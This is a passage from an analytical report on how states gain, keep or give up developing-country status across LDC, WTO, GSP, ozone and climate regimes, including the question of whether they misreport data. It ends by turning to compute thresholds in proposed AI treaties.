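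But these countries gave up less by refusing than Bangladesh would have. A country doesn't have to be an LDC to qualify for IDA's cheap loans, and Ghana was already borrowing heavily from IDA. All three countries also belonged to a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states with separate preferential access to the European market. The refusals therefore show that a government may forgo modest benefits to avoid the label, but not that it would give up a third of its exports to do so.

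A country joins the least developed countries list only if it agrees to, so governments that care most about prestige can stay off it. Those that join have usually decided that the benefits are worth the label, which helps explain why some later ask to stay on the list.

Prestige can still affect when countries leave the list. Bangladesh's interim government kept to the 2026 graduation date for months despite pressure from the country's largest export industry. When Laos graduated, its ambassador to the WTO called it a historic milestone that reflected decades of national effort.

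## How do states hold on to developing-country treatment in trade?

WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, whereas only the UN can put a country on the LDC list. The WTO's agreements do not define "developing country", according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, an explanation from Sweden's trade board. A member that calls itself developing can claim special and differential treatment.

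No income threshold ends a country's developing-country status in trade, so a government gains nothing by understating its income. In 2019 South Korea still called itself a developing country, although it belonged to the OECD and the G20 group of large economies and the World Bank classed it as high-income. It hid none of this, and other WTO members could only object, bargain or threaten.

### What Brazil, South Korea and China gave up

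The United States did all three. It proposed that the WTO withdraw developing-country status from members that met certain criteria, which The Korea Times (2019) listed as membership in the G20, membership in the OECD, high income by the World Bank's definition, and at least a 0.5% share of world trade. In July 2019 President Donald Trump set a mid-October deadline for progress on the WTO's rules. After that, the United States would stop treating members as developing if it thought they did not deserve the status.

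South Korea met all four criteria. On 25 October 2019 its finance minister announced that it would no longer seek special treatment in future negotiations (Chung and Roh, 2019, *South Korea to give up developing country status in WTO talks*). But it kept the privileges it already had (South China Morning Post, *South Korea abandons developing nation status in win for Donald Trump*). The most important of these protected its farmers and included a tariff of more than 500% on imported rice. The minister also promised to defend rice in any later talks.

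Brazil had moved first. In March 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, in return for Trump's support for Brazil's bid to join the OECD. The White House's *Joint Statement from President Donald J. Trump and President Jair Bolsonaro* puts the two promises side by side, while *Trade Outcomes from the Trump-Bolsonaro Meeting*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as an exchange. Agência Brasil (2019) reported that Brazil's foreign ministry stressed that the country would keep its flexibility under existing agreements.

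Brazil's reward was slow to arrive. In August the American secretary of state wrote to the OECD in support of Argentina and Romania but did not mention Brazil (Schandert, 2019, *Trump reiterates support for Brazil's entry into OECD*). Trump insisted in October that he stood by his promise. The OECD opened membership talks with Brazil only in January 2022.

China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang told a UN meeting that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. The United States had complained about China's claims for years, but China announced no concession in return and presented the decision as support for the trading system. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), a vice commerce minister added that China remained a developing country and would continue to stand with the Global South. China values the label "developing"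 for the allies it brings, whereas Ghana turned down the LDC label because it suggested weakness.

China also had less special treatment to lose than its developing-country status suggested. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it had to accept stricter terms than most developing members, including an immediate end to export subsidies.

A country loses something by giving up future claims to special treatment only if future negotiations produce agreements, and the latest round produced very little. WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The meeting ended without an overall declaration or a deal on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The ministers did adopt a decision on making existing special treatment work better in food safety and product standards, but it did not settle who should receive that treatment.

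Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* explains that a draft declaration on WTO reform also covered special treatment, but left any recommendations for action to the next ministerial conference. Talks continued in Geneva, and the officials leading them published their first reports in August. Kanth, a journalist who covers the WTO, wrote that the reports showed sharply diverging views. Members can therefore still call themselves developing, whatever their income.

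### An income threshold for export subsidies

One WTO agreement, the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, sets an income threshold for special treatment. It bans export subsidies, which are payments or tax breaks that a company receives only if it exports. Least developed countries (LDCs) are exempt for as long as they stay on the UN's list, and 20 named countries, including India, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria, are exempt until their income reaches $1,000 per head.

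In 2001, WTO ministers made this threshold harder to cross. A country now loses its exemption only after three consecutive years at or above $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars, which are adjusted for inflation. The WTO's own staff calculate and publish the figures each year. Because the years must be consecutive, a country just above the threshold could restart the count with a single low figure, much as it could under IDA's three-year practice.

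*United States Wins WTO Challenge to Indian Export Subsidies* (2019), a statement by the Office of the US Trade Representative, values the subsidies in dispute at more than $7 billion a year. Even with that much at stake, India's government accepted the WTO's 2017 calculations, which put the country above the threshold for 2013 to 2015. It argued instead that it had eight more years to phase out its subsidies.

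India had anticipated the problem, and in 2011 it joined Bolivia, Egypt, Honduras and Sri Lanka in proposing a footnote to the agreement that would start an eight-year phase-out when a country graduated. The other members never adopted it.

India then expanded its subsidies as the threshold approached. In 2015 it created the Merchandise Exports from India Scheme, which gave exporters credits worth up to 5% of the value of their goods. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) examines the scheme's effects by comparing products and groups of countries with different subsidy rates. India had set the highest rates for new markets, mostly in Asia, Africa and South America. But exports to those markets barely grew, from an average of $118.4 billion a year in 2009–2014 to $121.2 billion in 2015–2019, while exports to traditional markets, such as the United States and the EU, rose from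 $82.8 billion to $100.1 billion.

Dhingra and Meyer estimated that each percentage point of subsidy raised exports of a product to the traditional markets by about 3.2%, with no clear effect in the new ones. They argue that the extra competition for American drug and metal companies helped push the United States to bring a case, which it did in March 2018, about a year after India graduated.

The timing does not prove that India introduced the scheme because of the threshold. But a government trying to avoid notice would have been unlikely to start a large public subsidy that hurt influential companies in the United States.

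### The argument over eight more years

The dispute, DS541, centred on a clause that exempted developing countries not among the 20 for "eight years from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement". The WTO Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, so the United States argued that the clause had expired for everyone on 1 January 2003. India wanted the eight years to start at its own graduation, which would have exempted it from 2017 to 2025.

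India's best argument came from the rule on the 20 countries, which makes a graduate subject to the provisions that apply to other developing countries under the eight-year clause. India argued that if that clause expired in 2003, the rule would have no effect on a country that graduated later.

The panel of judges in the WTO's *India* (2019) rejected this. It reasoned that the rule determines only whether the eight-year clause applies to a graduate, not the clause's dates. The provision that graduates moved to had a fixed end date, so a country that graduated in 2000 would still have had three years left, but one that graduated in 2017 had none. India disputed whether the panel should follow the ordinary meaning of the words, but not what that meaning was.

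Egypt and Sri Lanka supported India for reasons of fairness. Developing countries that were already above $1,000 in 1995 had eight years to phase out their subsidies, while poorer countries that crossed the threshold later would have to stop at once. India's reading would also have helped other countries. Besides Egypt and Sri Lanka, Dhingra and Meyer list nine countries that had graduated by 2017.

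The panel answered that the poorer countries had already received more than richer developing countries. They could subsidise exports for as long as they stayed below the threshold, without phasing anything out. India's exemption had lasted 22 years, compared with eight for the richer group. The panel added that countries could see graduation coming, because it required three years above the threshold.

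Lawyers disagreed about the ruling. Regulating for Globalization's *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (2019) describes the wording as less than clear and points to another clause, which gives a listed country eight years to end its subsidies for a particular product once it becomes a competitive exporter of that product. It seems odd that a country should get no such period when its whole economy succeeds. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *India-Export-Related Measures* (2019) defends the panel for enforcing the text that members had agreed, under which transitional treatment was temporary.

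The panel had the better legal argument. Brazil and Thailand, both developing countries, agreed with its reading, as did Canada, the EU and Japan. The failed proposal of 2011 also suggests that India and its partners knew the text might not give them what they wanted. But Egypt and Sri Lanka identified a weakness in the design. A country that passes the threshold loses the whole exemption at once, which gives it a strong reason to contest the date.

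### India's appeal to a court that could not sit

The panel ruled on 31 October 2019, and India appealed on 19 November. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, but the United States had been blocking new appointments, and the terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the ruling never became binding. Dhingra and Meyer note the irony that the United States won its case but could not enforce the result because of its own campaign against the Appellate Body.

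The case stayed this way for more than three years. In June 2023 the two governments agreed to end six trade disputes, including this one, according to the USTR's *United States Announces Major Resolution on Key Trade Issues with India*. The next month they told the WTO that its members might not adopt the panel's report. India also agreed to remove extra duties on eight American products, including apples, according to Deccan Herald's *India, US notify WTO about mutually resolving all six trade disputes*.

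India had asked for eight years, and it went all eight without a binding ruling. It did change some of its policies. At the end of 2020, it replaced the 2015 credit scheme with one that refunds taxes exporters have paid, which WTO rules allow if the refund does not exceed the tax. The nonbinding ruling may have influenced this decision.

Bangladesh got extra years by persuading the General Assembly, and India in effect got them too by appealing to a body that had stopped working. Neither had to falsify its income. A government has less reason to fear reporting its income honestly when nobody can enforce the duties that follow.

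### Export limits on single products

The United States applied a much narrower threshold in its Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which let developing countries sell certain goods there without paying tariffs. A country could lose the preference for one successful product and keep it for all the others. The program covered more than 3,500 products from 120 countries and territories, according to CSIS's *Retooling U.S. Trade to Meet the China Challenge*.

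Hakobyan's *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and US Trade Policy* explains the rules, called competitive needs limits. A country lost duty-free access for a product the year after it sold more than a set value of it to the United States or supplied more than half of all American imports of it. The value limit was $180 million in 2017 and rose by $5 million a year. India lost duty-free access for gold necklaces in 2008 because its sales had reached $266 million in 2007, when the limit was $130 million.

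These limits give exporters a reason to sell less. Reporting false figures would help them little, because American customs officers record the imports.

Suppose the tariff is 5%, exporters bear all of it, and they earn a 10% profit on each extra sale. The table compares the duty they would owe each year if they lost the preference with the profit they would give up by stopping at $180 million.

| Sales without restraint | Yearly duty after losing the preference | Profit given up by stopping at $180 million | Gain from holding back |
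|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $300 million | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| $400 million | $20 million | $22 million | −$2 million |

Limiting sales is profitable for the industry as long as its unrestrained sales are below $360 million. But the limit applies to a country's total sales, which no single company controls. If ten equal companies sell a total of $200 million and one cuts its sales by 10%, the total falls only to $198 million. That company loses profit, and all ten still lose the preference. To stay below the limit, the companies would have to agree to restrict their sales, or the government would have to ration exports.

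The share limit is even harder to manage, because it also depends on what other countries sell. Argentina had exported no green olives to the United States for five years. In 2007 it supplied 66% of American green olive imports, and it lost the preference the next year.

Exporters could also openly petition for a waiver to keep the preference, much as governments ask for more time on the LDC list. Officials could waive the share limit if total American imports of the product were very small, or if no American company made a competing product at the start of 1995. These waivers reduced the need to hold back sales.

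A country could lose the preference even if its exports stayed below the limits. GAO's *U.S. Generalized System of Preferences*, a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the government could end the preference for a product once it judged the country competitive in it. Exporters that might lose their preference at any sign of success face something like the ratchet effect, and keeping sales just under a published limit protects them less.

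### Did exporters hold their sales down?

Hakobyan estimated how sales changed after exporters crossed a limit and were excluded from GSP, comparing each of the first three years of exclusion with the average before it. The study covers all 202 combinations of country and product that GSP excluded for more than two years between 1997 and 2010. These accounted for about $7 billion of imports in the year before exclusion.

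By the third year, exports had fallen by 75%. The countries' average share of American imports of the product had dropped by 42 percentage points, from 63%. Small exporters that had crossed the share limit suffered most of the losses, while the largest exporters, which had crossed the value limit, lost almost nothing. The limits were meant to move successful exporters off the scheme and make room for poorer competitors. But other GSP countries gained only seven percentage points of market share, while countries outside the scheme gained 29.

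Some of this decline might have happened anyway. A country often crosses a limit in an unusually good year, and a sudden success like Argentina's can fade without any change in tariffs. Hakobyan's comparison with an earlier average may not remove this problem entirely. But sales fell further for products with higher tariffs, which suggests that losing the preference caused much of the decline.

These losses show why a small exporter might want to stay below a limit. The study cannot show whether any did, because it includes only exporters that crossed one. The large exporters had little reason to try, since exclusion barely affected them, and the small ones often could not predict their market share.

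It is plausible but unproven that exporters deliberately stayed below the value limit. A density test could settle the question by checking whether exports pile up just below the limit, especially if economists also ran it on countries outside GSP, which had no reason to stop there. If exporters were responding to the limit, the pile-up should appear only among GSP countries and move up by $5 million each year.

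The limits are probably not affecting anyone's sales now, because the scheme expired on 31 December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*, and there is no sign that Congress has renewed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that in September 2026 Congress extended two other programmes, for Africa and Haiti, by two years. Exporters may still hope for a refund if GSP returns, because in 2018 Congress renewed it retroactively to cover a gap of nearly four months.

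### Trade policy after preferences end

Preferences may also affect how far a country opens its own market. Exporters normally have a reason to lobby their government for lower tariffs at home, because the government can trade those cuts for better access abroad. Exporters that already have duty-free access have less to gain from such a bargain. They may even lose from policies that raise exports, if exporting more would end the preference.

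Özden and Reinhardt (2005) tested this idea in *The perversity of preferences*, using data on 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000. Countries that the United States had removed from GSP adopted more liberal trade policies than those that remained eligible. If the preferences caused the difference, keeping them gives a state a reason to keep its own market closed.

But the United States did not remove countries from GSP at random. It ended preferences for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in 1989, after their exports had grown rapidly for decades. Hong Kong and Singapore already had almost no tariffs, so losing GSP can't explain their openness. South Korea and Taiwan had begun to cut theirs before 1989, partly under American pressure. Özden and Reinhardt used statistical methods to correct for this selection, but these work only if researchers can find a factor that affects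 removal and has no other link to trade policy. Such a factor is hard to find when the same government decides on preferences and presses countries to open their markets.

Other special treatment may also confuse the comparison. Hoekman and Özden, in *Trade Preferences and Differential Treatment of Developing Countries*, describe two main parts of such treatment: preferential access to foreign markets, and more freedom under WTO rules to protect industries at home. A country that has outgrown that access may face demands to give up that freedom, as South Korea did in 2019. Its tariffs could then fall because of those demands rather than because its exporters had started lobbying for open markets.

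Even if losing trade preferences leads countries to open up, it may not leave them better off. Consumers gain from cheaper imports, but the small exporters in Hakobyan's study lost most of their American sales within three years. A government that fights to keep its preferences may be protecting these companies, even if the preferences slow reform at home.

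## What happens in environmental treaties when classification rests on a state's own data?

WTO members choose their own status, but under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, a developing country's status depended on a numerical test that used a figure its own government reported.

The Montreal Protocol gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if its yearly consumption of the main controlled chemicals was "less than 0.3 kilograms per capita", according to *Article 5*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat. These chemicals were five CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and three halons, used to put out fires. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone and counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country of 10 million people would reach the limit at 3,000 weighted tonnes a year.

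A country could pass the test for Article 5 status when it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. Rising consumption did not automatically end that status. The treaty forbade Article 5 countries to exceed 0.3 kg per head, but a country that did so could ask the other parties to consider its case. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/15*, they might respond with a schedule for cutting back and with technical and financial help. Since growth alone did not lead to graduation, the temptation to understate consumption was strongest for countries that still wanted to get in.

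### What Article 5 status was worth

Article 5 status also determined who paid into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries switch to other chemicals, and who could draw on it. In September 1993 nine developing countries were outside Article 5, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993): Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Fund's staff estimated that ending the use of the chemicals in all nine would cost about $450 million, and ending production in South Korea another $186 million. The nine countries' contributions for 1993 came to only about $2.5 million.

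These countries had to give up halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, on the same timetable as rich countries. But doing so would bring their consumption below 0.3 kg per head before the 1999 cut-off, which would qualify them for the ten-year delay. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994), one delegate argued in July 1994 that his country no longer had to contribute to the Fund because its consumption had dropped below the limit in 1993.

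A state can graduate and then fall back below the threshold when a treaty classifies states by their use of whatever it restricts, because the duties that follow graduation require the state to cut that use. This rarely happens with income thresholds, because those duties don't usually lower a country's income enough to reclassify it.

A draft from the same meeting would have encouraged reclassified countries not to use the rest of the ten years. The final decision omitted this but urged them not to ask the Fund to pay for their national programmes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea were above the limit in 1993. A 2014 version of an American regulation, published by FindLaw, lists all four as Article 5 countries.

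### Did any state report a false figure?

There is no good evidence that a state falsified its consumption figures to gain or keep Article 5 status. The most suspicious cases are Jordan and Bahrain, which both qualified after revising their data.

In June 1991 the Secretariat reported that five countries, including Jordan and Bahrain, were above the limit by their own figures. Jordan protested that its earlier data were wrong. The other parties gave it time to submit new data, which put it below the limit. Bahrain did not object at first, but in February 1993 it corrected its figures for 1986 and added figures for 1991 that showed it was eligible. The parties reclassified Bahrain from 1991, along with Malta, which had submitted its data late.

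The Secretariat did not accuse either country of falsification, and honest mistakes are a plausible explanation. Bahrain had about half a million people, so it would have crossed the limit at roughly 150 tonnes, and a few badly recorded shipments could have decided its category. It also had little money at stake at that point, since it owed the Fund only $69,428 for three years. Neither Jordan nor Bahrain made the chemicals, so an auditor could have checked their import figures against the exporting countries' records.

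Still, the Secretariat saw the risk and proposed that the parties stop reclassifying countries because of corrected data when this gave them a financial or other advantage, with Jordan perhaps the last exception. In 1994, several delegates wanted to allow reclassification after a careful check of the new figures, while one thought it went against the spirit of the treaty.

The parties settled the matter that October in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*. A country may correct its data, with an explanatory note, but the correction can't change its category for the year in question. If a government reports 0.32 kg per head and later revises the figure to 0.28, it stays outside Article 5 for that year, whether the revision fixes a real mistake or is deliberately false.

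Taken literally, the rule also protects a government that underreports. If it first reports 0.28 kg and later admits that the figure was 0.32 kg, it keeps the lighter duties for that year. The rule prevents states from gaining by correcting their data later, but it does not penalize a false first report.

### Countries that filed no data

Many governments had no reliable figures to report. In 1990 the parties had decided that no country could have Article 5 treatment until it submitted complete data showing it was below the limit. In practice the Secretariat classified countries temporarily, using incomplete data or information from other sources. By July 1994, 34 countries had temporary classifications, and the Secretariat acknowledged that a few of its classifications had been wrong, with some countries using more than the limit and others less.

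Failing to report data did not guarantee a country the lighter tier. Brunei, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had filed no data by September 1993, and the Secretariat put them outside Article 5 based on what it knew. But a poor country that probably used very little could get the benefits without reporting anything. Several delegates wanted a time limit on getting benefits this way, and one said that countries should gain nothing from reporting late or not at all.

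Decision VI/5 set the limits:

| Situation | What happens to the country |
|---|---|
| It has not reported, but probably qualifies | It can have temporary status for two years |
| It has not reported but has asked the treaty's committees for help | It can have up to two more years |
| It fails to report base-year data within a year of getting approval for its national programme and for money to build up its ozone office | It loses the status unless the parties decide otherwise |
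| Its data later show that it is above the limit | It keeps funding for approved projects but gets no new ones |

An earlier draft set no limit on the extension for countries that asked for help. The final version also treats poor statistics as a problem that money and advice can solve, which makes sense if most of the governments that had not reported were unable, rather than unwilling, to count their imports. But the problem continued after the 1994 deadlines. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties adopted another decision in 2003 on temporarily classified countries that had not reported, although some of these had joined only recently.

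### Reasons to report more

Governments also had a reason to report high consumption, because the treaty measured cuts against each country's own past consumption. For CFCs, an Article 5 country's baseline was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per head, whichever was lower. It had to hold consumption at that level from 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

Suppose a country of 10 million people used 1,000 tonnes a year in the baseline period. It could then use 500 tonnes in 2005. If it reported 1,500 tonnes instead, it could use 750. Overreporting would increase its allowance until the reported baseline reached 3,000 tonnes, the limit of 0.3 kg per head. A government that wanted the best terms would therefore report as much as it plausibly could while staying under that limit. Most developing countries were so far below it that exaggeration would have helped them more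 than understatement.

A low baseline can make a treaty's limits harder to meet, as the pandemic showed. Since 2016 the Montreal Protocol has also covered HFCs, which replaced earlier refrigerants and strongly warm the climate. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline includes average use in 2020 to 2022, when some economies had almost stopped importing. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023), several countries then expected to exceed their baselines in 2024. The parties agreed to put off reviewing the compliance of eight of them.

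A second group, which includes India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, has a baseline period of 2024 to 2026. Until the end of 2026, these countries have a reason to import or produce more HFCs, or to report that they have.

### Who has left, and who refuses

Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia voluntarily gave up Article 5 treatment by asking to leave the treaty's list of developing countries, according to the rulings listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification*. All five had joined the European Union or were about to, and EU law already required them to phase out the chemicals faster, so they lost little by giving up the status. By contrast, Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan applied to be treated as developing countries.

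In October 2023 the United States tried to have China reclassified as a developed country. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) noted that this was the first time one country had nominated another. The American delegate pointed out that China had become one of the world's largest economies. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau replied that countries should nominate themselves, and Kuwait wanted a wider set of indicators than economic growth. Bahrain, which had once gained Article 5 status by correcting its data, recalled that past decisions had all been based on consumption.

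Bahrain had the stronger legal point. Article 5 has no income test, and its consumption test closed in 1999, so China's present wealth is not a ground for removing it. China therefore had nothing to gain under this treaty from hiding its wealth. The American case is easier to defend on fairness, because the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million and donors pay for it under categories that date from the treaty's early years. But the proposal left out Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which are also rich and have Article 5 status.

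The parties set the proposal aside in 2023, and the United States made no further progress at the 2024 meeting. In *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties*, CEI, an American advocacy group, calls on Congress to withhold money until China's status changes.

### Moving between the climate convention's lists

The UN climate convention of 1992 classifies countries by name and sets no threshold. Annex I lists the countries that belonged to the OECD at the time, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe. Annex II lists only the OECD members, which must also help pay for developing countries' climate measures. Ghosh and Woods (2009) point out that the convention has no agreed procedure for graduating a country from developing to developed status. The parties can amend the lists only with the consent of the country concerned, unlike with the LDC list.

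Changing categories has been difficult even for countries that wanted to. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, blamed onerous procedures and contentious politics for the mixed results of their attempts.

Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I in 1999, two years after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for most Annex I countries. The limits were usually based on 1990 emissions, and a country that stayed below its limit could sell the difference. Kazakhstan's emissions had fallen steeply after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it could have made money by joining the group with heavier obligations. With a limit of 100 units and emissions of 60, for example, it could have sold 40 units without making any cuts.

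Other governments didn't agree to add Kazakhstan to Annex I. As a compromise, they agreed in 2001 that it would count as an Annex I country for the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified the protocol, but not for the convention itself. Kazakhstan ratified in 2009 but still had no emission limit, because that required an amendment to Annex B, the protocol's list of national limits. Belarus had obtained such an amendment in 2006, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. Depledge argued that governments should relax the amendment procedure to bring in new participants, despite the environmental concerns. The main concern is that a country buying the spare emission units can emit more, although the seller has made no new effort to cut emissions.

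Türkiye wanted to move in the other direction. As an OECD member it was on both Annex I and Annex II from the start, although it was much poorer than most other countries on them. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to take it off Annex II and recognise its special circumstances. It joined in 2004, but its place on Annex I kept it from receiving money from the main UN climate fund. Türkiye ratified the Paris Agreement only in 2021, after foreign lenders offered it more than €3 billion, and declared that it would implement the agreement as a developing country. It never needed to understate its income, because its case rested on the published figures.

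Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I at their own request in 2010 and 2013. Both were already EU members with targets under EU law, so the change made little practical difference. Leaving the ozone treaty's list of developing countries had similarly made little difference to them.

Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have always counted as developing countries under the convention, even though Qatar reports one of the highest incomes per head in the world. These states have not hidden their income, but that is weak evidence of their honesty, since a false figure would have gained them nothing.

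### Who has to pay for climate finance

The lists matter less for emissions than they used to, because the Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every member to submit a climate plan, but they still matter for finance. Article 9.1 requires developed countries to provide finance, but the agreement doesn't say which countries count as developed. In practice the countries on Annex II have accepted the duty, and they have pressed China and the rich Gulf states to share it.

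At the Baku conference in November 2024, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily and said that contributing would not affect a country's status as a developing country or as a recipient.

This clause deals with a form of the ratchet effect. A government that pays voluntarily this year might worry that others will treat the payment as proof that it can afford to pay every year. If contributing can't affect its status, it has less reason to hide what it gives. While rejecting the duty to pay, China announced at Baku that it had provided and mobilised about 177 billion yuan ($24.5 billion) for other developing countries since 2016.

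The clause did not settle who must pay. In June 2025, a group of developing countries that includes China and Saudi Arabia asked for a formal agenda item on the duty of developed countries under Article 9.1. The dispute over this item and another on trade measures delayed the start of the mid-year talks in Bonn, according to e-mc2.gr's *Bonn Bulletin*. That November, governments meeting in Belém, Brazil, agreed on a two-year work programme on finance that covers all of Article 9, including 9.1.

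The argument was still unsettled when they met again a year later. The UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* of 22 November 2026 repeats the Paris Agreement's principle that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances". Donors can cite the last phrase to argue that a country's duties should grow with its income, while China and its partners can cite the differentiated responsibilities.

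According to the same draft, members of the Paris Agreement had submitted 140 first reports under its transparency rules, and experts had finished reviewing 112 of them. These reports cover emissions and progress on national plans, and were due by the end of 2024. The agreement has about 195 members, so dozens had still not reported, although the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to do so. A country that misses a climate report does not lose its status as a developing country, whereas under the ozone treaty's 1994 rules, a temporarily classified country could lose its status for failing to report.

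### Factories that made more waste gas to earn credits

Self-reported data can also mislead when a high figure brings a reward. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. It warms the climate so strongly that, under the Kyoto Protocol's accounting, destroying one tonne earned as many credits as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, or 2% of its output. Destroying that waste earns 2.34 million credits. If the factory runs its process less carefully and the waste rises to 3%, it earns 3.51 million. At €10 a credit, the extra waste is worth €11.7 million a year, and burning it costs only a small fraction of that.

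Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, who studied projects of this kind in Russia, reported in Nature Climate Change in 2015 that all the projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another very strong greenhouse gas, raised their waste gas to levels never seen before once they could earn credits by producing more of it. The rules for projects in developing countries were meant to prevent this by admitting only older factories and limiting how much waste could earn credits. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

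The companies, rather than the Russian state, decided how to run the factories, and they were not trying to avoid graduation. They exaggerated the benefit of the projects, because much of the gas would not have existed without the credits. They did not have to falsify their meters to do this, since the factories really did make and destroy the extra gas. An audit of the meters alone would therefore have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, Schneider and Kollmuss had to compare each factory's waste before and after the factory could earn money from it.

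After the credits lost most of their value, the error seems to have shifted to underreporting. China and India, the main producers, reported large cuts in HFC-23, which implied global emissions of about 2,400 tonnes in 2017. But Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from atmospheric measurements that emissions had reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018 (Nature Communications, 2020). The difference could come from factories that don't run their incinerators as reported or from unreported sources. In 2023 the ozone treaty's technical panel still found a considerable gap between reported and measured emissions. China opposed a proposal to limit emissions of the gas, saying such limits could not be applied everywhere.

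### Banned CFC-11 in the air over eastern China

The best-known failure of self-reported data under the Montreal Protocol concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses should have ended worldwide by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in Nature that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%, since 2012.

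A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, again in Nature. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes carries air from the Chinese mainland. They combined these with weather records to work out roughly where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

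The motive for China's illegal CFC-11 production was commercial and had nothing to do with its status as a developing country. The consumption test had closed in 1999, and 7,000 tonnes spread over 1.4 billion people is only 0.005 kg per head, a sixtieth of the old limit. Foam makers told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. There is no proof that China's central government knew how much illegal production there was. If it didn't, its reports were honest mistakes rather than deliberate understatement.

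The case is still the best evidence from these treaties that outsiders can catch a false national figure without the state's cooperation, much as night lights can expose exaggerated growth figures. Publicity also seems to have helped, since China closed illegal plants and later measurements showed that eastern China's emissions had returned to about their pre-2013 level by 2019.

However, the first warning was published six years after the rise began. Eastern China accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the global increase, and there were too few stations to locate the rest. In 2023 the parties asked the Secretariat for a list of possible sites for new stations and for ways to pay for them. IISD reported that gaps between countries' reports and atmospheric measurements were again among the most contentious subjects at the parties' 2025 annual meeting.

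## Would states hide computing power or AI capability to avoid heavier treaty duties?

The ozone treaty could classify a country by its use of a few named chemicals. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a comparable measure of computing power or AI capability, which are harder to quantify, and private companies would hold most of the data. No such treaty is in force, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Any answer therefore has to rest on analogy, theories of secrecy, and how governments and companies behave under existing rules.

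### What the proposals would regulate

Most proposals focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, they generally set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and regulate models above it. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

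*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four set thresholds. Three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, and the fourth is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A more recent proposal, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), would also require evidence that a model is well beyond the previous state of the art.

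| Proposal | Training runs it would regulate | Training runs it would ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate threshold | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Stauffacher | Above a line between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, if the model is also capable enough | No fixed ban |

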